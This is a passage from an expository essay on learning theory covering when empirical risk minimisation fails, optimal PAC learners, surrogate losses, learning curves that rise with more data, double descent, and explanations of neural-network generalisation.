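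The careless version needs more interviews as the town grows. Suppose there is no society, and nine interviews in ten are with the same resident while the rest are spread evenly over the other 999. The careless version then needs about 7,000 interviews to reduce its expected risk to 5 per cent. In a similar example with infinitely many points, it never learns.

Uniform convergence fails here because, whatever the sample, some rule in the class fits it perfectly and is wrong almost everywhere else. If the only labels were "member" and "star", the class would contain every labelling of the town and would be hard for any method to learn. The detailed labels make the problem easy, but only for a learner that uses them. Daniely and colleagues suggest that a good version of ERM could output only a few different rules for any given true rule.

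This failure happens only when there are a very large number of labels. Daniely and colleagues show that the worst version of ERM needs more data than the best learner by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of labels, apart from a further logarithmic term in the accuracy. The logarithm of the number of labels is 693 for the town and 2.3 for a problem with ten labels.

### When every rule in the class is a bad choice

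*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) changes the example so that ERM's failure can no longer be blamed on the tie-break. In the original example, one could make that defence because the careful version also minimises training error. Suppose everyone knows that the society has exactly 500 members. Every rule in the class must then name 500 people, so "star for everyone" is no longer in the class.

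Suppose the interviews reach only non-members. After 100 interviews, the record contains about 91 of the 500 non-members. The other 909 residents are 500 members and 409 non-members, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. A learner that has to choose a rule from the class must label 500 of the 909 as members. Typically about 225 of those will be non-members, so the learner will be wrong in about 45 per cent of future interviews.

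The careful method described earlier predicts "star" for everyone until the interviews include a member. Here it makes no errors, and its guarantee of 60 interviews still holds. Half the town would not answer "star", so this rule is known to be false. The method succeeds anyway because the risk counts only the people the interviews reach.

A learner is proper if it always outputs a rule from the class. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that every proper learner needs a number of cases proportional to the size of the town, even though some rule in the class makes no errors. In an infinite version of the problem, no proper learner succeeds. ERM is proper however it breaks ties, so both results apply to every version of it.

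The one-inclusion algorithm is a general method that does not have this limitation. To predict the label of a new case, it lists all the ways the class could label the training cases and the new case together. Several of these labellings may agree with the known labels and differ only on the new case. The algorithm chooses among them using a plan, made in advance, that limits how many mistakes it would make if each case in turn were the unlabelled one. Computing the plan can take a great deal of computing time.

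In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, Pabbaraju (2026) established exactly how much data this kind of learning requires by proving Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture about the DS dimension, their measure of a class's richness. If some rule in the class is perfect, the number of cases needed for a risk of ε grows in proportion to the DS dimension divided by ε. The learner that achieves this takes a majority vote among one-inclusion predictors trained on successively longer parts of the data.

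### Convex losses in many dimensions

ERM can also fail when the learner chooses a list of numbers instead of a labelling. In stochastic convex optimisation, the learner picks a point within distance 1 of the origin in d-dimensional space. Each case assigns a loss to every point. The loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards or is straight, and the losses at any two points differ by at most the distance between them. The learner aims for a low expected loss on new cases. Fitting the weights of a linear predictor is often a problem of this type.

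Stochastic gradient descent is a simple method that works in any number of dimensions. It starts at the origin and takes the cases one at a time, moving a short way in the direction that reduces each case's loss fastest. It then outputs the average of the points it visited. After one pass through n cases, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 cases.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan first showed that ERM has no such guarantee. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gives a stronger example. With d = 600, one can choose 2¹⁰⁰ directions such that the angle between any two is at least 60 degrees. Each case selects each direction with probability 1/2, and the loss at a point x is

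the larger of 1/2 and the greatest distance that x extends along any selected direction.

At the origin, the loss is always 1/2, the lowest possible value. At the far end of a particular direction, it is 1 if the case selects that direction and 1/2 if not, so it averages 3/4. After 90 cases, about 2¹⁰⁰/2⁹⁰ = 1,024 directions have never been selected. The far end of any of these has a training loss of 1/2, so ERM may choose it, and the expected loss is then 0.25 above the minimum. Stochastic gradient descent stays at the origin, where the loss is flat.

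Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, calculated how much data ERM needs if it breaks ties as badly as possible. To come within ε of the minimum expected loss in d dimensions, it needs about d/ε + 1/ε² cases, while good methods need about 1/ε². With a million dimensions and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million cases compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even so, the worst version of ERM needs far fewer cases than uniform convergence, which takes about d/ε², or 10 billion.

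The origin also minimises the training loss in Feldman's example, so one could again attribute the failure to how the tie was broken. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave an example with a single, bad minimiser, but the number of dimensions it needed was exponential in the number of cases, n, and some points with very slightly higher training loss did well. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct a problem with only 6n dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, the minimiser is unique and its expected loss exceeds the best possible by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. Every point whose training loss is within about 1/n^1.5 of the minimum also has an expected loss that is too high by at least such an amount.

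The usual fix is to add to the training error a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the origin, with a weight of about 1/√n. The sum then curves upwards in every direction, so replacing one case moves the minimiser only slightly. A point that hardly depends on any single case does about as well on new cases as on the training data, so the excess loss returns to about 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Feldman shows that another common penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, does not fix the problem.

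With the squared penalty, the training loss may be about 1/√n above the minimum, where n is the number of training cases. For 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, that is 0.01. In Burla and Livni's problem, every solution whose training loss is within about 0.000001 of the minimum overfits. Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, can also overfit on this problem if it runs for long enough. These are worst-case problems, and Burla and Livni do not claim that typical convex problems resemble them. But they do show that the general guarantee for good methods cannot come from a property shared by all low-loss solutions.

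### The logarithm that ERM can lose with two labels

For two labels, the fundamental theorem rules out failures this severe, but ERM can still need more data than necessary. This is clearest when some rule in the class makes no errors. For a class of VC dimension d, ERM is then guaranteed a risk of order (d/n) · ln(n/d), while the best learners achieve order d/n, ignoring a term for the confidence level.

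The extra logarithm can arise from cases that the sample misses. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of bowl, all of them tasty, and the class contains every rule that labels at most ten kinds "not tasty" and the rest "tasty". Its VC dimension is d = 10. After n = 4,605 bowls, about ten kinds remain untasted, and ERM may label those ten "not tasty". Its risk is then 1 per cent, which is 4.6 times d/n.

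A majority vote can reduce this error. We split the data into three equal parts, run ERM on each, and label new bowls by a vote of the three resulting rules. Each part is missing about 215 kinds, so each rule can still have ten wrong exceptions, but the vote is wrong only on kinds that at least two rules get wrong. If ERM picks each rule's exceptions at random from the kinds missing from that part, the vote is wrong on an average of 0.3 kinds, a risk of 0.03 per cent. Even if ERM always picks the first ten missing kinds in alphabetical order, the vote is wrong on only five or six.

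In this example, choosing "always tasty" would also have worked. But *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) reports that for some classes, every proper learner, meaning one that must choose a rule from the class, has an extra logarithmic factor in its error. A vote avoids this factor because its result need not belong to the class. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for this kind of guarantee.)

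Steve Hanneke found the first learner without the extra logarithm in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). It runs ERM on many overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote among the resulting rules. Larsen writes in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that the method had little practical influence, partly because the number of parts grows too quickly. Larsen proved that bagging, which practitioners had used since 1996, is also optimal. Bagging trains each voter on a random resample of the data. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) gives the number of resamples as 18 ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of cases and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million cases and δ = 0.05, that is about 315.

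Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, then proved that the three-way vote is enough. Their bound includes a factor of ten million, so it isn't useful for samples of ordinary size. The result describes how the risk shrinks as data accumulate, and does not show that three voters would beat one on a particular data set.

ERM compares better with other methods when no rule in the class is perfect. Its excess risk is then of order √(d/n), and no method can improve on this for all distributions. Hanneke and colleagues found a gap between ERM and the best possible method only by treating the risk of the best rule, τ, as a separate quantity. For small τ, the unavoidable excess risk is about √(τd/n), and ERM and every other proper learner can exceed it by a factor of √ln(1/τ). This factor is about 2.1 for τ = 0.01 and 3.0 for τ = 0.0001.

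One alternative to empirical risk minimisation (ERM) looks for pairs of good rules that often disagree. Suppose two rules each have a risk of 10 per cent and disagree on 4 per cent of cases. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so both are wrong on 8 per cent of all cases. Among the cases where they agree, the error rate is 8/96, or 8.3 per cent, so those cases are easier than the full set. The method repeats this step on the easier cases, then trains one rule for the cases where every pair agreed and another for the rest. If the good rules rarely disagree, ERM is already accurate enough, because its choice among them makes little difference.

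This method is optimal except for very small τ. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a learner that is optimal for every τ, up to a constant factor. The constant is 200 million, so this too is a result about rates.

### Minimising a different loss

These comparisons assume that ERM can find the rule with the fewest training errors, but for many classes this is impractical. A linear classifier, for example, predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. A small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient methods can't use it to improve the weights. Finding the weights with the fewest errors is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in the worst case.

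Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a convex function of the score that stands in for the error count. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the two most common choices are

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − ys) and logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−ys)).

Support vector machines use the hinge loss and logistic regression uses the logistic loss. Both losses are large when the score is far on the wrong side of zero and small when it is far on the right side. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every error, so a rule with an average hinge loss of 0.05 is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. Both losses are also convex, which makes the minimum easy to find. Feldman notes that people often replace non-convex problems with convex ones for this reason.

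The rule with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest errors. Suppose a spam filter uses only x, the number of exclamation marks in a message. It computes the score s = wx and classifies the message as genuine if the score is positive. Ninety per cent of messages are genuine and have one exclamation mark, and the other 10 per cent are spam and have 20.

| Weight w | Average hinge loss | Error rate |
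|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 10% |
| −0.05 | 0.945 | 90% |

The hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where the filter classifies every message as spam. With w = 1, it would accept every message and misclassify only the spam, but each spam message would have a loss of 21 because its score is so far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Minimising the logistic loss also gives a negative weight. More data do not help, because the negative weight results from the distribution rather than the particular sample.

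Adding a constant to the score solves the problem here. With s = 2 − 0.2x, genuine messages score 1.8 and spam scores −2, so both the hinge loss and the error rate are zero. More generally, Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that if the scores can be any function of the features, minimising the expected hinge or logistic loss also minimises the error rate. For a restricted class, the user has to assume that some rule in it has a low surrogate loss, which is stronger than assuming that some rule makes few errors.

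## When more data makes the fitted rule worse

In the previous section's problems, another method did better than ERM on the same data. ERM can also do worse with more data than with less.

A learning curve plots a method's expected risk against n, the number of training cases. The expected risk averages over all training sets of that size, so one unlucky sample cannot make the curve rise. Most people expect the curve to keep falling as n grows. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) cites a textbook by Richard Duda, Peter Hart and David Stork, which states that it does for real-world problems.

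In *Open Problem*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked how far ERM can be expected to improve with more data, and gave two examples where it does and two where it doesn't. In other work that year, they called a method risk-monotone if one more training case never raises its expected risk. They proved that ERM is not always risk-monotone in classification, regression or density estimation. For linear rules without a constant term, the expected risk can rise at any sample size under the squared, absolute and hinge losses.

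### Two kinds of delivery

In an invented example of this type, a courier predicts how long each delivery will take by multiplying its distance by a fixed rate. Every delivery actually takes one hour, but 95 per cent cover 1 km and 5 per cent cover 10 km. The courier considers two rates, 1 and 0.1 hours per km, and the loss is the absolute error in hours.

The first rate is exactly right for short trips and 9 hours too high for long ones, so its risk is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The second is right for long trips and 0.9 hours too low for short ones, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. After one delivery, ERM picks whichever rate fits it, and the expected risk is

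0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.855 = 0.470.

After two deliveries, a single long trip is enough to make ERM choose the worse rate, because an error of 9 hours outweighs one of 0.9. The probability of at least one long trip is now 0.0975, and the expected risk rises to 0.489.

ERM switches to the worse rate when more than one delivery in eleven is long, assuming it keeps the better rate in a tie. With up to 10 deliveries, one long delivery is enough to cause the switch. With 11 to 21 it takes two, and with 22 to 32 it takes three.

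| Deliveries | 1 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.470 | 0.613 | 0.491 | 0.565 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.483 |

The curve rises until the tenth delivery, drops at the eleventh, and then rises again. Between drops, the number of long trips needed for a switch stays the same, while each new delivery gives another chance of reaching it. The swings never stop, but they shrink as the data grow. Allowing every possible rate would not help, because one of these two rates always has the lowest total absolute error.

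With squared error, ERM over all possible rates chooses a compromise between the two, and the expected risk rises only temporarily. Suppose one delivery in a thousand is long. The expected risk is 0.082 after one delivery, about 0.096 after 70, and 0.079 after 1,000, and it eventually approaches the best possible value of 0.074. A small sample usually contains only short trips, which happen to give a rate close to the best one. A somewhat larger sample is more likely to include a long trip, and squared error gives that trip a hundred times the weight of a short one. Only a much larger sample contains enough short trips to balance it.

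The rise can also come later. If the long trips cover r km and are rare enough, the curve peaks at about r² − 1 deliveries, which is 99 for 10 km and 9,999 for 100 km. So for any sample size, there is a distribution for which one more case makes the forecasts worse.

Methods other than ERM can also do worse with more data. Suppose a tenth of a town's residents live in the centre and answer "yes" to some question. The rest are spread equally over five suburbs, evenly spaced on a circle around the centre, and answer "no". A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts that each resident will give the same answer as the nearest person interviewed. Its expected error is 18 per cent after one interview and 22 per cent after two. The error rises because the second interview nearly doubles the chance of including someone from the centre. Each suburb is closer to the centre than to any other suburb, so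 a "yes" from the centre leads to wrong predictions for every suburb where nobody was interviewed.

### A falling ceiling

These results are consistent with the guarantee for ERM in the first section, which is an upper limit on the excess risk, the amount by which the risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class. The courier's absolute errors lie between 0 and 9 and there are two rules, so the limit is 9 × √(ln 2/(2n)). Between 11 and 21 deliveries, the limit falls from 1.60 to 1.16. The actual excess risk rises from 0.04 to 0.11 but stays far below the limit. The swings must eventually shrink because the limit tends to zero as n grows.

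The courier's class also leaves out the right rule, a constant forecast of one hour. Viering and colleagues likewise used misspecified models in their counterexamples, and they asked whether maximum likelihood is monotone when the model is correct. Maximum likelihood, which is ERM with log-loss, picks the distribution that makes the data most probable. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Sellke and Yin (2025) showed that it is monotone for normal distributions with unknown variances and for gamma distributions with an unknown scale, using proofs found by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

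For a normal distribution with a known mean and unknown variance, the formula gives an expected KL divergence from the truth of 0.82 after three observations, 0.36 after four and 0.23 after five. Each further observation reduces the divergence by less than the one before. With one or two observations the expected divergence is infinite, because the estimated variance can be extremely close to zero.

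### Least squares near the point of exact fit

The second kind of rise can occur even when the model is correct, as it does in ordinary linear regression. Suppose there are d = 50 independent standard normal features. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise with variance 1, and the squared true weights sum to 1. Always forecasting 0 then has an excess risk of 1.

Least squares picks the weights with the lowest squared error on the training data. With fewer than 50 cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that gradient descent finds this solution if it starts with all weights at zero.

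Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected risk. In this case the excess risk is

(1 − n/d) + n/(d − n − 1) for n below d − 1, and

d/(n − d − 1) for n above d + 1.

At n = 49, 50 and 51, the expected risk is infinite. A typical run still has a finite risk, but extreme runs are common enough to make the average infinite. The table also shows ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the squared error. The ridge values are large-sample approximations for the best penalty.

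| Cases | Excess risk, least squares | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 5.6 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Someone with 60 cases would do better on average to throw away 50 of them before running least squares. Least squares needs 102 cases to beat a constant forecast of 0.

The first formula has two parts. The features of n cases point in n of the 50 possible directions. The smallest fit recovers the part of the true weights that lies in those directions and sets the rest to zero. On average, this leaves out a share 1 − n/d of the true weights' squared length, so this part of the error falls steadily as n grows.

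The second part comes from noise, and it grows with each new case. To fit a new case exactly while still fitting the earlier ones, the weights can move only along the part of the new case's features that no combination of earlier cases reproduces. After 10 cases, this part has a squared length of about 40, so fitting a noise term of 1 adds only about 1/40 to the excess risk.

After 49 cases, only one new direction is left. The part of the next case that lies in this direction has length |z|, where z is a standard normal number. If z = 0.1, fitting a noise term of 1 moves the weights by 10 and adds 100 to the excess risk. Values of z near zero are common enough that 1/z² has an infinite average.

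The peak therefore lies where there are just enough cases to determine the fit. With far fewer cases, many exact fits exist, and some have small weights. With about 50, there is essentially one exact fit, and it has to reproduce the noise, even if that requires very large weights. With many more cases, no exact fit exists, and least squares averages the noise instead of reproducing it.

With less noise, the curve first falls, then rises to the peak and falls again. In Nakkiran's example, with 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.01, the formulas give an excess risk of 0.19 at 900 cases, 1.1 at 990 and 0.10 at 1,100. This shape is called double descent. The name is recent, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak to much earlier work on linear classifiers by Manfred Opper, Robert Duin and others. A similar peak appears when the number of cases is fixed and the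 number of features grows, the form researchers have studied most in neural networks.

The finite-class bound does not apply here, because there are infinitely many sets of weights and squared error has no upper limit. Sellke and Yin's theorem covers linear regression with normal features and noise, but the expected log-loss is finite only beyond the peak, where the curve is already falling.

### Ridge regression and its limits

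Ridge regression minimises the total squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so the fit no longer has to reproduce the noise exactly. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that with the best λ the expected risk never rises as cases are added, for any true weights and any number of features, provided that the features are independent standard normal variables and the noise is normal with constant variance.

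The best λ here is the number of features times the noise variance, divided by the sum of the squared true weights, which is 50 in the example. A Bayesian would get the same fit as the posterior mean under a normal prior with variance 1/50 on each weight. A user does not know the noise variance or the true weights, and would normally choose λ by its performance on held-out data. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that with any λ above the best value, the risk does not rise as data are added. A user who is unsure can therefore choose a larger λ, though the risk will be higher than at the best value.

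They also found an example where a second case raises the expected risk even with the best λ for each sample size. It has two features, only one of which is active at a time. In 98 per cent of cases the first is active and the outcome is exactly 1. In the other 2 per cent the second is active and the outcome is 20 or −20, at random. With the best λ, the expected risk is below 8.157 after one case and above 8.179 after two. The second case nearly doubles the chance that the data include a noisy outcome. A heavy penalty would limit the damage, but because the same λ applies to both features, it would also worsen the estimate for the first.

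The rise is tiny, and the example depends on noise that differs sharply between the two features. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the best ridge penalty always gives a falling curve for normal features with unequal variances or correlations. They supported this with numerical checks but did not prove it.

Bayesian inference has a more general guarantee. If the truth is drawn from the prior, more data never increases the expected log-loss on the next case. This expectation is an average over the prior, so the expected loss for a particular truth can still rise while the average falls.

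### Making any classifier monotone

Monotonicity is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that ignores its data has a flat learning curve, but it is harder to combine with good performance. In 1996 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no universally consistent classification method is monotone. A method is universally consistent if its risk approaches the lowest possible value for every distribution. Such a method has to consider ever more complicated rules, and it seemed that moving to them must sometimes increase the risk.

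Pestov disproved the conjecture for two labels in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2022). The method divides the possible cases into cells, predicts the majority label in each, and splits a cell only under strict conditions. It learns slowly because the sample must grow by very large amounts between stages. Mhammedi had earlier constructed consistent methods in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020), but their risk falls with high probability, which is a weaker property than a falling average.

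Bousquet and colleagues then showed how to convert any classification method into a monotone one. Their procedure trains the original method on longer and longer initial stretches of the data. At each stage it compares the new rule with the current one on a fresh block of cases, and switches only if the new rule's error rate is lower by a clear margin. Each block is four times the size of the last.

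This is not quite enough, because the comparison can occasionally select a worse rule, and any chance of switching to a worse rule raises the expected risk. Bousquet and colleagues therefore deliberately make the output slightly worse, by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. When there are two labels, the procedure first checks on another block of data whether the chosen rule or its opposite makes fewer errors, and keeps the better one. Then, with probability 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the block, it ignores that check and picks one of the two at random.

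When the block grows from 100 cases to 400, the probability of a random pick falls from 0.05 to 0.025, which lowers the expected risk. The probability of switching to a worse rule is at most 0.025, and the procedure scales the two effects so that the gain is always at least as large as the possible loss. Between stages, the procedure ignores additional cases, so the learning curve stays flat.

The loss in performance is moderate in theory but could matter in practice. With m cases, the monotone version's error is guaranteed to be no more than about the original method's error at some sample size between roughly m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(ln m/m). A user with 30,000 cases might therefore get only the performance of the original method with 1,000, which would be a poor exchange if the original method's error already falls as data is added.

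The theorem covers classification with any finite number of labels, where the loss counts errors. Bousquet and colleagues left other losses, including the courier's absolute error and squared error in regression, as an open problem. They also did not know whether, for every class that can be learned, ERM can break ties in a way that keeps its learning curve from ever rising.

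## Neural networks: when the hypothesis class does not state the assumptions

Someone who runs ERM over a small hypothesis class assumes that some rule in the class predicts well. Users of neural networks also choose a class, but it rules out almost nothing. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the result, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The arrangement of the units is called the architecture, and the hypothesis class contains every rule that the architecture can produce with some setting of the weights.

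Neural networks are usually trained by running stochastic gradient descent on the weights, often until the network makes no errors on the training data. This is a form of ERM. But as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, large networks can represent practically any continuous function, so the hypothesis class is too large to express assumptions about a problem.

### Networks that fit random labels

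Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that the hypothesis class explains little about why neural networks generalise. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives the accuracies for networks trained without a penalty on the weights or other measures against overfitting.

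| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels leave nothing to learn, so a test accuracy of about 10 per cent was inevitable. Surprisingly, the networks fitted those labels almost perfectly, and took only a little longer than they did to fit the true ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, because the networks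 had learned the remaining pattern while memorising the noise.

If a bound on the gap between training and test accuracy depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of cases, it must also hold for random labels. The small Inception network's gap with random labels was 90 percentage points, so the bound must allow a gap that large. Such a bound therefore cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

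Practitioners normally use penalties, which favour a smaller part of the class, but these explain little of the small Inception network's accuracy. Adding a penalty on the weights and randomly cropped copies of the images raised its test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that gradient descent does not limit the network to a small part of the class either, because a network limited to a small set of rules would have made many training errors on random labels. Training may still lead to simple rules when the labels follow a simple pattern, but that restriction depends on the data and cannot be determined from the class alone.

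### How training chooses among perfect fits

Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, so the explanation must lie in which of them training finds. A linear rule with two features shows how gradient descent can lead to one setting rather than another. Suppose the only training case has both features equal to 1 and an outcome of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). For a new case with features 1 and 0, these three settings predict 1, 2 and 5 respectively.

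Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features of the training case. If both weights start at zero, they grow equally and stop at (1, 1), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With more cases, the weights are a combination of the training cases' features. Any other exact fit adds a component at right angles to all of those features, which makes the weights larger without changing any prediction on the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this tendency towards small weights acts as a hidden penalty, but note that it does not explain why some architectures predict better than others. The smallest exact fit in linear regression can also predict very badly on new data when there are about as many cases as features.

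A common proposal is that training deep networks finds flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. The weights of such a network can be rounded coarsely, so it takes fewer bits to describe. However, flatness can differ between networks that make identical predictions. If a unit replaces negative values with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged but changes how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts this and that flatter solutions do not always predict better, but still considers the connection between flatness and better prediction real because flat solutions are easier to compress.

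Wilson doubts that the training method is the main cause. Jonas Geiping and colleagues found that gradient descent on the whole training set at every step did nearly as well as the stochastic version. That rules out only randomness as the explanation, since both methods follow the gradient. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues provide better evidence. They drew weights at random until a setting had a low training loss, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as ones trained in the usual way. This suggests that the architecture already favours good rules, because far more of the settings that fit the data predict well than badly. Wilson reports that larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple solutions, but calls the reason an open question.

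### A shared preference for simplicity

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks succeed on so many problems because real data are simple in the same sense as the rules that networks are biased towards. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, which also underlies Solomonoff's mixture. The no-free-lunch theorems average uniformly over all labellings, almost all of which have no short program. Only about one in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits.

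A classifier that predicts well can compress labels. If its average log-loss on 10,000 yes-or-no labels is 0.3, a standard coding method can store the labels in about 4,330 bits. Storing the classifier itself might take another 2,000 bits, for a total of 6,330 instead of 10,000. For labels chosen by coin toss, the probability of a saving this large is below 2^(−3,600). Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried. Raw data can be compressed too. A general-purpose compression program reduced a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes when the data had been randomly shuffled first.

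One experiment tested whether networks prefer simple rules outside the field they were designed for. It used convolutional networks, which are built for images and treat neighbouring pixels as related. Tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays were converted into images with one pixel per feature. The networks still predicted well, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

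They also studied language models. The probability that GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. In another experiment, they had GPT-2 models generate sequences of 100 binary symbols and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated. The average was 98.36 symbols for random sequences, 98.00 for the smallest GPT-2 model before training, 60.81 for the same model after training, and 46.34 for the largest trained model.

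With 100,000 sequences from each source, even the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is clearly not due to chance, but it is tiny. Nearly all the preference for repetition in this experiment came from training on text, so the result is much better evidence that text is regular than that the architecture favours simplicity.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a learner should be flexible but prefer simple solutions. To illustrate this, they combined the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network, with those of a larger vision transformer, using a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless the larger network fitted the data better.

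| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| Vision transformer | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two collections and fell three points short on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Wolpert had asked for a formal assumption about which learning situations are probable. The assumption that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity is a serious candidate, but the support for it is empirical. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real datasets are like, or be sure that all of them fit this assumption.

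### Bounds based on description length

Wilson argues that networks seem mysterious only to theories that measure the size of the whole class. An older bound weights the rules instead. Fix a prior P over a countable set of rules before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

risk of h ≤ empirical risk of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The last term closely resembles the penalty that worked in Grünwald and Langford's classification problem. If a rule that takes L bits to describe has a prior weight of about 2^(−L), rules with short descriptions get small penalties. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.10 for a 1,400-bit description and 0.24 for an 8,000-bit one.

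Random labels for the same images contain about 166,000 bits, because each choice among ten categories takes 3.3 bits. A network that reproduces them all needs a description at least about that long. Its penalty is then 1.07, which correctly makes the bound useless. Unlike a bound based on the size of the class, this one can distinguish training on true labels from training on random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Using refined bounds of this type, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed with 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

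Wilson also shows that other methods behave in the same way. A Gaussian process, which is Bayesian inference with a prior over functions, can fit partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well. A high-degree polynomial behaves the same way if the penalty is heavier on higher powers. In Wilson's simulations, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did at least as well at every sample size as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial.

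Sterkenburg and colleagues object that none of this connects simplicity as such with good prediction. The classical guarantee depends on the size of a class, and Wilson's bound depends in the same way on weights fixed in advance. There are at most about 2^1,400 rules with descriptions of 1,400 bits. One could give the same weights to equally many convoluted rules, and the bound would hold for them just as well. Which rules have short descriptions also depends on the programming language, as it does for Solomonoff's mixture.

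Wilson is right that the bound needs no assumption about the world and can certify a network after training. But the bound does not explain why rules with short descriptions in our languages fit real photographs, or why training finds those rules. Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the structure of real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a substantive assumption presented as a general principle of method.

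There are several ways to defend that assumption. The world might be simple, though Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. People might make datasets simple by how they select, measure and label things. Or the explanation might differ between fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues trace the usual simplicity bias to the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and report that it is nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for tabular data.

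### Justification without an explicit model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of ERM needs a hypothesis class that the user can justify separately from the method. They grant that deep learning has "no crisp separation between inductive bias and learning algorithm". The assumptions that matter come from the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together, and changing the training procedure can produce very different predictions from the same class.

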